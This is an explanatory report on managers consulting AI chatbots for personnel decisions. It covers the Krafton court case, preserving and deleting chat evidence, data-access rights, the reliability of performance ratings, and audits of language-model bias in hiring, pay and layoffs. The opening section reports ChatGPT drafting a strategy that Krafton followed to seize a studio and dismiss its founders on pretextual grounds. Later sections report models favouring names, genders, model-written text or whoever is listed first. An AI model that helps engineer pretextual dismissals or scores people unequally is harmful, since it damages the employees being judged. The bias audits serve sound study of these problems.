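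He kept asking. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also prepared a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario," which Kim shared with his head of strategy, Richard Yoon. Will found that Krafton followed most of its recommendations over the next month:

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did in June 2025 |
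|---|---|
| Present the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely that they were considering it |
| Lock down the publishing rights on Steam, the online game store | Took control of the studio's Steam access, so the studio could not release the game |
| Prepare materials for a legal defense | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

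Negotiations stalled. On June 27 Yoon wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover," and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent all three men dismissal letters on July 1. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

During the lawsuit, Krafton replaced that reason with two others. It argued that the founders had secretly stopped doing their jobs, and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about and accepted the founders' smaller roles. The downloads were wrong, but the men made them to protect the studio's work and did not mean to deceive anyone. She called the new justifications pretextual, meaning they were not Krafton's real reasons.

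She ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with full control of the studio, including the decision on when to release the game. She did not reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control that the contract promised. She also extended the basic earnout deadline by 258 days, to September 15, 2026, and left the question of any money owed for a second phase of the case. The two sides settled in mid-2026.

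The ruling concerns a breach of contract. Will treated the chats as ordinary evidence and did not hold that chief executives are barred from consulting chatbots. Commentators gave the chats more importance than she did. Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* fairly describes the prompts as a key piece of evidence that exposed Kim's true intent. But the law firm also writes that the court found Krafton had intentionally prevented the sellers from achieving the earnout, a question Will had expressly reserved for the second phase.

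Krafton would probably have lost without the ChatGPT evidence. Neither of its new reasons met the contract's definition of cause, regardless of Kim's motive. Motive mattered more to Will's further finding that Krafton would not have dismissed the three men over the downloads alone. She could also draw on Park's warning and Kim's own messages for that finding. The chats were most useful in showing where the steps of the takeover came from.

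The case is also unusual because few employees sell their company to their employer and negotiate the permitted grounds for their own dismissal. The sellers could afford a trial with 1,538 joint exhibits because as much as $250 million was at stake. Most American workers can lose their jobs for any lawful reason, so a payroll analyst would generally have to prove something like discrimination or retaliation rather than a broken promise, and she would be much less likely to get her job back. The method of proof still applies to ordinary cases. Courts in discrimination cases also compare the reason an employer gave at the time with the reason it gives later, and a dated chat can show which one the manager had in mind.

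### Deleting the chat

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about canceling the earnout. The court learned of ChatGPT's answer anyway, because he had repeated it to Park on Slack. Managers create similar records when they forward an answer to HR or paste it into a review.

A party to a US lawsuit must preserve relevant information from the time it knows, or should know, that litigation may come. That can be well before anyone files a complaint, and the duty covers AI chats, according to Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production*. A manager who asks an AI how to dismiss someone "without getting sued" may have created evidence that she expected a lawsuit. If her employer later claims that the chat is protected as work product because she expected litigation, it will struggle to argue that she was still free to delete it.

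According to the law firm Sidley, a party seeking sanctions in federal court over lost electronic evidence must show that someone should have preserved the information, that the person responsible failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that it cannot be restored or replaced. The court may then order measures to repair the harm. If it finds that the party who lost the evidence meant to deprive the other side of it, it may tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against them. Employers face requests for such sanctions in discrimination cases. In *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York partly granted an employee's request for sanctions over electronic information that the defendants had failed to preserve.

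Temporary chats make it harder to preserve evidence, because they disappear without anyone deciding to delete them. An employer that expects a claim has to tell the manager to stop using them for the matter and to save what she has. The messaging app Signal has a comparable feature. In a May 2026 opinion, Delaware's Court of Chancery found that the controlling stockholder and senior officers of World Wrestling Entertainment had destroyed evidence. After receiving instructions to preserve it, they had set Signal chats to vanish within hours or less. In *From Signal to ChatGPT*, Stuhlmiller and Guarnera (2026), whose firm represented Krafton, discuss disappearing messages and AI-assisted legal advice together as risks for company directors.

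Closing an account can look worse than the chat would have. *Career-Altering Sanctions* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes a case against Regions Bank in which a judge suspected that a lawyer's brief contained quotations made up by ChatGPT and ordered the lawyer to produce his chat history. He replied that the account no longer existed. Subscription emails then showed that he had bought a paid plan four days before filing the brief, although he had testified that he used the free version.

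The provider's copy can also be disclosed in a lawsuit that does not involve the manager. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over millions of ChatGPT logs with references to users anonymized, the National Law Review reports. The logs did not include temporary, deleted or Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Anonymizing users may not remove the names of employees they wrote about, although a strict confidentiality order limits who may read the logs.

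### Access requests in the EU and the UK

Under the GDPR and its UK version, an employee can ask her employer for a copy of her personal data. She doesn't have to sue, hire a lawyer or give a reason, and the request is normally free. The employer has one month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex.

Opinions about a person count as that person's data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's written comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. On the same reasoning, the manager's doubts about Maria and the assistant's advice on rating her are Maria's data. She has a right to the data, but not automatically to the whole document. In a 2023 Austrian case, the court held that the employer or other controller must reproduce the data faithfully, with as much of the surrounding text as the person needs to understand them. It would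 not be enough for the employer to tell Maria that it holds "performance comments".

The employer may withhold some material, but not merely because it is embarrassing. It has to weigh the interests of other people in the chat, such as Tom, who spoke in confidence. UK law also exempts legally privileged material and, if disclosure would harm the business, management planning. The planning exemption could cover an unannounced layoff, but it weakens once the employer announces the layoff.

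Finding the chat is the harder part. The employer may be able to search a business workspace, but it may not know about a chat in the manager's private account, even though the employer is probably still the controller of that data. According to its guidance, the UK regulator does not expect employers to have staff search their private devices and accounts unless there is good reason to believe those devices and accounts hold relevant data. Maria could improve her chances of getting the chat by naming the manager, the dates and the product in her request.

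Redacting an employee's name protects her from strangers who read the chat, but it also makes her less likely to see the chat herself. A search for "Maria Keller" would find the manager's original prompt but miss the redacted one, although Maria is entitled to the data in both.

Deleting the chat after the request arrives can be a crime in the UK. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offense for an employer or its staff to erase or conceal information to keep it from a person entitled to receive it.

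Employees in the United States have no comparable general right. Some states let workers inspect their personnel files, and California's privacy act lets employees of larger businesses request the personal information their employer has collected. In other states, a worker usually has to start a legal claim to get access to such records.

### Rules on keeping personnel records

Federal rules require private employers with at least 15 employees to keep the personnel records they make for one year after making the record or taking the personnel action, whichever is later. After an involuntary dismissal, they must keep that person's records for one year after the dismissal. If the employee files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case is over. California sets the basic period at four years.

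These rules cover records about hiring, promotion, pay, layoff and dismissal, including a chat that ranks three people for a layoff. It is less clear whether the employer "made or kept" a chat in a manager's private account, and the federal rule long predates chatbots. An employer that wants to be safe would treat the chat like the manager's handwritten notes from a selection meeting and put a copy in the file.

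Suppose a manager uses a temporary chat on January 4, 2027 to choose whom to lay off, and an employee loses her job on January 15. OpenAI may delete its copy of the chat by early February. In most states the employee has 300 days, until November 11, to file a federal discrimination charge, and the employer has to keep her personnel records until January 15, 2028. The chat would no longer exist for most of that time.

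In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. An employer can usually justify keeping the records of a dismissal until the deadline for legal claims has passed, but it would have trouble explaining why a manager's chat history still contains a former employee's sick days years later.

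## How much a performance rating says about an employee

A lawyer, a regulator or the employee who later reads a manager's chat will find mostly the manager's opinions. The assistant had little else to go on when it ranked the three team members, so how good its advice is depends on how much a manager's opinion reveals about an employee. Psychologists have studied that question for about a century.

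Researchers assess ratings in two ways. *Interrater reliability* is how closely two people who rate the same employees agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). *Validity* is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, two payroll supervisors who both admire people who stay late will rate the same employees highly, even if those employees make the most mistakes.

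### How far supervisors agree

The most familiar estimate of agreement between supervisors comes from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), a meta-analysis of earlier studies. It found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance. Coworkers seemed to agree with each other even less. Raters were always more consistent with themselves than with one another, so if a manager gives Maria the same rating in June and December, this is mainly evidence that the manager's opinion of her hasn't changed.

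Newer estimates are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, objected that earlier averages included pairs in which one rater was a more senior leader rather than the employee's direct supervisor. They kept only the 22 samples in which both raters supervised the employee directly, and found an average of 0.65, with 0.67 for ratings made for research and 0.60 for ratings made in the ordinary running of an organization. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also found an average of 0.65, from 132 samples. Their average was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs, and they advise against using a single average for all jobs. For a payroll analyst's annual review, 0.6 to 0.7 seems reasonable.

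Raters also agree more when they have known the employee's work for longer. In Rothstein's (1990) study of 9,975 employees from 79 organizations, agreement rose most strongly over the first 12 months of exposure. It correlated with the logarithm of the number of months at 0.73 and 0.65 for two types of rating. On a logarithmic scale, going from three months to six is the same increase as going from six to twelve. A manager who took over a team in September therefore has a weaker basis for her December ratings.

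### What a gap between two ratings means

Suppose the manager who has to cut one job rates Ana one standard deviation above Ben. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and on a five-point scale it can be less than one point. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) and that the ratings have a reliability of 0.52.

Rescale the ratings so that their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1. Of that variance, 0.52 belongs to what raters agree about and 0.48 to everything else, such as the manager's tastes and what she happened to see. The chance that Ana is really better than Ben on what raters agree about follows in three steps:

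1. The best estimate of the real gap is 0.52 × 1 = 0.52, smaller than the rated gap, because high ratings tend to contain some good luck and low ones some bad luck.
2. The remaining uncertainty about each person has a variance of 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25. For the gap between two people it doubles to 0.50, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71.
3. The estimated gap is 0.52 / 0.71 = 0.74 standard deviations above zero, and a normal distribution has 77% of its area below that point.

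The chance is therefore about 77%. In nearly one such case in four, a manager who dismisses Ben loses the better employee. The same calculation gives these results for other gaps and reliabilities:

| Source of the ratings | Reliability | Half a standard deviation apart | One apart | Two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, 1996 estimate | 0.52 | 64% | 77% | 93% |
| One direct supervisor, ordinary workplace use | 0.60 | 67% | 81% | 96% |
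| One supervisor, newer average | 0.65 | 69% | 83% | 97% |
| Average of two independent supervisors, each at 0.52 | 0.68 | 70% | 85% | 98% |

A manager is most likely to ask for help when two people seem close, so her situation is probably best described by the column for half a standard deviation, where the rating is right about two times in three. Her own comparison may be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests, because if she is a strict rater, she is strict with both of them, but a personal dislike of Ben would still bias it.

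The 0.68 for two supervisors comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, which divides twice the reliability of one supervisor's rating by one plus that reliability (1.04 / 1.52 = 0.68). The formula assumes that the two raters make independent errors. A colleague who has listened to the manager complain about Ben all year is less useful as a second rater, because the two will probably make some of the same errors. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the average is only 0.59.

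If their errors are identical, it stays at 0.52. This is roughly what happens when an assistant turns the manager's impression of Ben into a score or a better-written paragraph. The assistant has read only her account, so it repeats her mistakes, and pasting the same notes into another assistant doesn't add an independent account. An assistant could still help if the notes contain facts that the manager weighed badly, for example if she forgot that Ben's late projects were also the largest.

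### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated where differences in ratings come from. They used two data sets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager had ratings on three dimensions of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. With seven raters per manager, they could distinguish a high opinion that everyone shared from one that a single rater applied to all three dimensions.

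| Source of the differences in ratings | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The employee's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The remaining few percent came from the rater's position as a boss or subordinate. These ratings were meant to help managers develop, not to decide their pay or dismissal, so the shares may not apply to a layoff. But *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, a later study of supervisor ratings, found a similar split, with a little over 27% for general performance and over 49% for rater-related effects.

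Some of what influences raters has little to do with the employee's work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of earning the supervisors' trust, compared with 24% for those who had.

Gender can affect both how managers describe employees and how they value the behavior they describe. Kieran Snyder's *The Abrasiveness Trap* (2014), an article in Fortune, examined 248 reviews volunteered by people in the technology industry. Among the reviews with critical feedback, 71 of 94 for women criticized the employee's personality, compared with 2 of 83 for men. People may have been more willing to send in reviews they resented, so the real difference is probably smaller. *Inside the Black Box of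 Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) studied reviews at one large technology company and found that descriptions of taking charge were associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women. An assistant given a manager's notes that call an employee "abrasive" therefore starts from a judgment that gender may have influenced, before adding any bias of its own.

### Whether disagreement is error

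The 0.52 figure started a dispute that psychologists have not fully settled. In *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued that disagreement between raters is not all random error, because raters also differ in systematic ways. One supervisor may see Ben with clients and another in meetings, and both may rate him accurately. The correlation between raters can then underestimate reliability. It can also overestimate it, for instance when two supervisors share a prejudice. Murphy and DeShon preferred *generalizability theory*, which separately estimates how much scores vary with the rater, the occasion, the task and other factors.

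Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that two raters are like two versions of the same test, so the correlation between their ratings is the right measure of reliability. They said Murphy and DeShon were confusing reliability with validity, and that a measurement model did not need to explain how raters form their opinions. In their rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon called these ideas outdated and argued that a measurement model should fit the process that produces the scores.

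Murphy and DeShon seem right that a lone supervisor can know something real that others missed. This doesn't help an assistant much, because it has one supervisor's notes and can't tell whether they reflect special knowledge or personal dislike. The chance that Ana is better on what raters agree about is still 77%, but that doesn't fully answer whether she is the better employee, because some of Ben's merits may be visible to only one person.

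### Ratings, results and the employee's own view

Objective results, such as sales totals, offer another check on a rating. In *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*, Bommer and colleagues (1995) pooled 50 samples with 8,341 employees and found a correlation of 0.39 between the two kinds of measure, after correcting for measurement error. Ratings and results therefore shared only about 15% of their variance. They often measure different things; a sales total, for example, leaves out the work an employee did to train colleagues.

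Results can be unreliable too. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement* (2005), a meta-analysis of how stable performance measures are over time, estimated a test-retest reliability of just 0.50 for objective measures in complex jobs. Counts over short periods, such as Maria's three errors in five weeks, deserve caution. If a typical analyst on her team averages two errors in five weeks and errors occur at random, that analyst will make three or more in about a third of five-week periods.

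Employees often rate their own performance differently than their managers do. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings, across 115 samples with 37,752 people. A manager's view is therefore a poor predictor of what an absent employee would say, though employees aren't necessarily right, since they have obvious reasons to rate themselves generously.

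Results like these led some psychologists to argue that employers should stop rating people. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) sets out both sides of the debate. Critics argued that raters disagree with each other, that ratings are only weakly linked to performance, and that decades of attempts to improve them had been disappointing. They also argued that one rating cannot serve conflicting purposes such as setting pay and helping people improve. Defenders replied that employers evaluate performance whether or not they write down a number, and that the alternatives have their own problems. Informal use of AI assistants strengthens the defenders' case. If a company abolishes ratings and still has to cut a job, a manager can ask an assistant to rank her employees based on her notes, and the resulting judgment is harder to compare or audit than a rating.

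### When an assistant rates the work itself

An assistant can add evidence if it sees the employee's work and not just the manager's opinion of it. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) tested this on 744 pieces of knowledge work. It compared ratings from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with those from individuals and groups of people, and judged both against the consensus of outside experts. An earlier version of the study found that GPT-4's ratings were more consistent than human ratings but showed a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others.

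The accuracy of a model's ratings depends on how the manager sets up the task. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that when models rated people one at a time without clear objective standards, their scores clustered near the middle of the scale and were often too lenient, both familiar faults of human raters. When the models rated several people together, the scores spread out and became more accurate. With noisy but objective information about performance, the models were substantially more accurate than human raters. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, found similar leniency with résumés. Models often gave such uniformly high scores that the researchers compared the résumés in pairs instead.

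The most detailed evidence on models as raters comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, in most cases at least three times each. On the Portuguese essays, every model's scores correlated with human scores to a similar degree (0.47 to 0.56), but the models differed widely in strictness. The average gap between the harshest and the most lenient model was 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching to another version from the same provider could move scores by up to 133 points.

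Scoring an essay repeatedly made a model's average score more stable but didn't bring it up to human accuracy. On three of the four sets of English essays, the models were less accurate than a second trained human rater. Asking a manager to rate the same employee twice has the same limitation.

A model's strictness matters less for the layoff than for Maria's annual rating. The layoff compares Ana with Ben, and if one model reads comparable reports from both with the same instructions, its harshness affects both. "Below expectations" is an absolute judgment, so a harsh model can cost someone a raise. If one manager uses ChatGPT and another uses Claude, their teams face different standards, and a product update in the middle of the review season can change the standard within one team. Sunkavalli could correct most of the recoverable error with 30 to 100 essays that people had scored, but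 few managers have 30 independently scored work samples for a payroll job.

Most jobs also produce less writing to judge than an essay contest does. The assistant can assess Ben's written report, but not whether he calmed an angry client or covered for a sick colleague. Another assistant may also have written part of the report. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that a language model gave model-written feedback higher scores than human raters did, and gave teaching assistants' feedback lower scores. If that preference extends to workplace writing, Ana could gain an advantage just by having ChatGPT write her reports.

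### When an assistant rewrites the manager's opinion

Managers who want help with a review usually supply their own conclusions. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of how reliably models check each other's output, includes a typical prompt. It tells the model to act as an experienced HR partner and write a "clear and balanced summary" from the employee's name, the review period, key strengths, areas for growth, project examples and readiness for promotion. Unless the manager attaches something else, the model sees only what she chose to enter. It can make the summary sound balanced, but it can't account for the employee's best project if she left it out.

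In the study, models also answered questions about a draft career vision statement, and their answers on qualities such as empathy and a cohesive narrative barely changed from run to run. A model can be just as consistent in approving a well-written review of the wrong person, so this consistency does not show that a review is accurate.

Models are better at interpreting a manager's comments than at judging whether they are accurate. *Taking it easy* (Speer and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 with language models trained to score the text of performance appraisals, using thousands of comments from six organizational data sets. The specially trained models were more reliable than human coders, and ChatGPT came close to them. Such scoring could help an employer notice that two managers mean different things by "solid". But it measures how favorable a comment is, and the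 comment is still one person's opinion of the employee.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when evaluators may use a model to polish their text. It took place at ICML, a machine learning conference where reviewers write an assessment of each paper and score it. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted AI assistance, the organizers randomly moved 10% to reviewers who were not allowed to use it. The rest could go to reviewers who were allowed to use models to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper.

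| Average result | AI prohibited | AI allowed for limited help |
|---|---|---|
| Paper score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Rated quality of review, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews became about 7% longer and senior reviewers rated them slightly higher, but the verdicts barely changed. An additional 1,000 characters was associated with a quality rating 0.20 points higher, and adjusting for length halved the difference between the two groups. In a separate comparison of reviews of the same 940 papers, reviews written under the permissive policy were again longer, but senior reviewers did not rate them higher.

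In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using a model said they had used one anyway, so the experiment measures the effect of permission rather than of AI use itself. Managers also write appraisals largely from memory, whereas peer reviewers have the whole paper in front of them. If anything, that makes polishing an appraisal less likely to improve the judgment behind it.

Readers can mistake length for substance. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2022, in which evaluators rated reviews as higher quality when researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information. An HR officer with thirty appraisals to approve could easily make the same mistake.

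The danger is greater when polishing also changes the meaning. Suppose the manager's notes on Ben consist of three short remarks, and an assistant turns them into a professional paragraph:

| Manager's note | What a polished draft might say | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Slow in spring" | "Struggled to meet deadlines consistently" | Which reports were late, by how long, and out of how many |
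| "Argued with Sam in March" | "Would benefit from a more collaborative approach" | What the argument was about, and whether there were others |
| "Clients like him" | "Builds strong client relationships" | Which clients said so, and when |

The draft still rests on three remarks, but it now presents one argument as the employee's way of working and one slow season as a habit. The manager's rough notes at least showed how little evidence there was. Asking the assistant that wrote the draft to check it is a weak safeguard if the assistant favors text like its own, as the model in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* did.

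### Questions that bring in more evidence

Redesigning the rating form does little on its own to improve ratings. In their 1980 review, *Performance Rating*, Landy and Farr concluded that the format of a rating scale explained only about 4% of the variance in ratings. There is better evidence for keeping records and using shared standards. In *Organization of Information in Memory and the Performance Appraisal Process* (1996), DeNisi and Peters had managers keep structured diaries of their employees' work. Those managers recalled more and distinguished better between employees when rating them.

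Shared criteria also help. In *frame-of-reference training*, managers rate practice cases, compare their ratings with those of experts and discuss what good and poor performance look like. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of this training and found that it improved rating accuracy by about half a standard deviation.

These studies tested people following a procedure, and an assistant could take a manager through a similar one. Before drafting anything, it could ask the same questions about Ana, Ben and their colleague, and request a date and a work record to support each criticism. It could also cover one criterion for all three people before starting on the next. Sunkavalli found that having a model score each dimension of an essay separately halved the halo effect. A manager may also reduce it by considering how all three people meet deadlines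 before moving on to their manner.

The manager still has to look up the facts. Suppose she finds that Ben delivered two of his eleven reports late, both in April, when he was also covering for Ana. That detail is more useful than any rewording of "slow in spring," and Ben can correct it if it is wrong.

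## Bias in advice on hiring, promotion, pay and layoffs

When a manager asks an assistant to choose between Ana and Ben, the manager's notes may already be unfair to one of them. The assistant adds its own bias if its advice about the same record changes with the name on it or with who comes first in the prompt. Researchers have tested this mostly in hiring, rather than in promotion, pay or layoffs, because résumés are easy to collect and alter.

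### Matched pairs and the four-fifths guideline

A *matched-pair test* changes only a name or another identity cue and compares the two answers. Economists developed it to study employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than comparable ones with distinctively Black names. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters published a version that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer (cited in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

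With a language model, researchers can show both versions to the same evaluator in separate conversations. Most pairs get the same answer twice, so the researchers count the pairs that get different answers. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave White names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would divide about evenly, and chance would almost never produce an imbalance this large.

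The *adverse impact ratio*, which doesn't require matched pairs, is the selection rate of the less favored group divided by that of the most favored group. Under a 1978 US guideline known as the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that its selection procedure is related to the job. If a company promotes 12 of 100 women and 9 of 100 men, the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75. Promoting one more man would raise it to 0.83, above the threshold.

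The ratio is of little use to a manager choosing among three people, because one decision can change it sharply. It can also be too imprecise for researchers. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes an audit of 11 models in which the ratio showed some disparities but could not support strong conclusions, so the researchers turned to matched pairs.

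The ratio also depends on how common the outcome is. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of about 3 points gave a ratio of about 0.67, because employers called back only about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names. The same gap between 50% and 47% gives 0.94. For layoffs, the ratio also depends on whether the employer counts the people who lose their jobs or those who keep them. If a company lays off 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, men lose their jobs at twice the rate of women, but the ratio of the rates at which they keep them is 80/90, or 0.89.

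### From favoring White names to favoring Black names

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the role of an HR hiring manager and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call each candidate. They used 6,006 real ads for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of candidates per ad. The table shows six of the models. "None detected" means the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

| Model | Race gap in percentage points | Gender gap in percentage points |
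|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

Of the 13 models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, nine favored Black names and four showed no detectable race gap. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the nine gaps, including Gemini's, were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models.

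Earlier research often found the opposite. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, White-associated names won 85% of comparisons and Black men fared worst. That study tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a search system can match résumés to jobs. Its result still matters for résumé search but is weak evidence about the advice a chat assistant gives.

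Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first overshot and has since moved models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favored White names in 2023, slightly favored Black names in 2024 and showed no detectable gap in 2026. But the reversal on race depends on a single model from 2023, and some evidence on gender contradicts the account. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2. Overall, these were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, so at least some models favored women before the supposed turning point.

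An average can also hide opposite gaps within a group. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés, by An and colleagues, in which models from 2024 gave Black women higher scores and Black men lower ones. A race gap averaged over men and women could then be near zero.

### Two people in one prompt

A manager asking about layoffs usually wants the model to compare people, but most audits show it one person at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then swapped the names and repeated the question. Across 70 occupations, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored the woman overall. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering were no less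 biased.

That difference is substantial by the four-fifths measure, since 43.1/56.9 is 0.76, which is below 0.8. But when the same models scored each résumé alone from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible. Rozado's candidates had similar qualifications, so a slight preference could decide many of the comparisons, as it could between Ana and Ben.

The order of the résumés mattered more than gender. The 22 models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and the preference was significant in 21 of them. A manager who lists her team alphabetically may therefore give Ana an advantage over Ben. If she asks again with Ben first and the recommendation changes, the assistant has no stable preference between them.

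### Company details and the wording of the job

A manager's chat also contains details that a simple test leaves out, such as the employer's name, its culture and how few places there are. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models treated candidates almost equally across race and gender when given simple hiring prompts with an instruction against bias. They then added a company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

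Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gap came from praise for diversity on careers pages by removing every diversity-related phrase from the text about Meta. The gap stayed about the same size. They also could not predict which prompts would produce a gap. When the prompt included details about Meta, three commercial models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, and returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

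Other wording can favor men and White candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Job ads with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the models' scores for women, and ads that asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" lowered them for candidates who weren't White. The profiles stated gender or race outright, and a follow-up test showed that this label was the main cause of the differences. Managers mostly use much larger models, where the effect may differ in size. Still, the experiment gives a reason to replace "not a good cultural fit", a common phrase in notes about employees, with a description of what the person did.

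### Promotions and layoffs

The experiment closest to the manager's layoff question appears in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was a benefit in half the scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and a harm in the other half, such as a layoff, an eviction or the blame for a failed project. For the promotion and the layoff, the models received managers' assessments of two employees. Each pair appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped.

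| | Choice benefits the person | Choice harms the person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women chosen | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Significant gender gap in the workplace example | Yes, women favored for promotion | No significant gap in layoffs |
| Advantage of being listed first | 57.2% chosen | Little or none |
| Differences by ethnicity | Very small, slightly against White candidates | None detected |

The percentages combine work with medicine, housing, crime and politics, so they are not estimates for promotions or layoffs. In the results for individual scenarios, women had a significant advantage in promotions and in every other beneficial scenario except two medical ones. Among the harmful scenarios, the only significant gap was in a relationship dispute, where models blamed the man more often.

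The layoff result is reassuring but not conclusive. If Rozado divided his roughly 24,000 decisions evenly, each scenario had about 2,000, and a preference two points away from parity could easily have been due to chance. The preference for the first person listed nearly disappeared when the choice was harmful, so models may handle harmful choices differently in general, not just with respect to gender. The report doesn't establish why. It also used synthetic materials rather than a real manager's notes.

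### Pay

Salary advice can favor men even where hiring advice favors women. Gerszberg and colleagues found that most of the older models they tested rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but offered them lower salaries. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents on the dollar, for Mistral in consulting. Across all industries, Mistral's gap was less than 3 cents.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences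 between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

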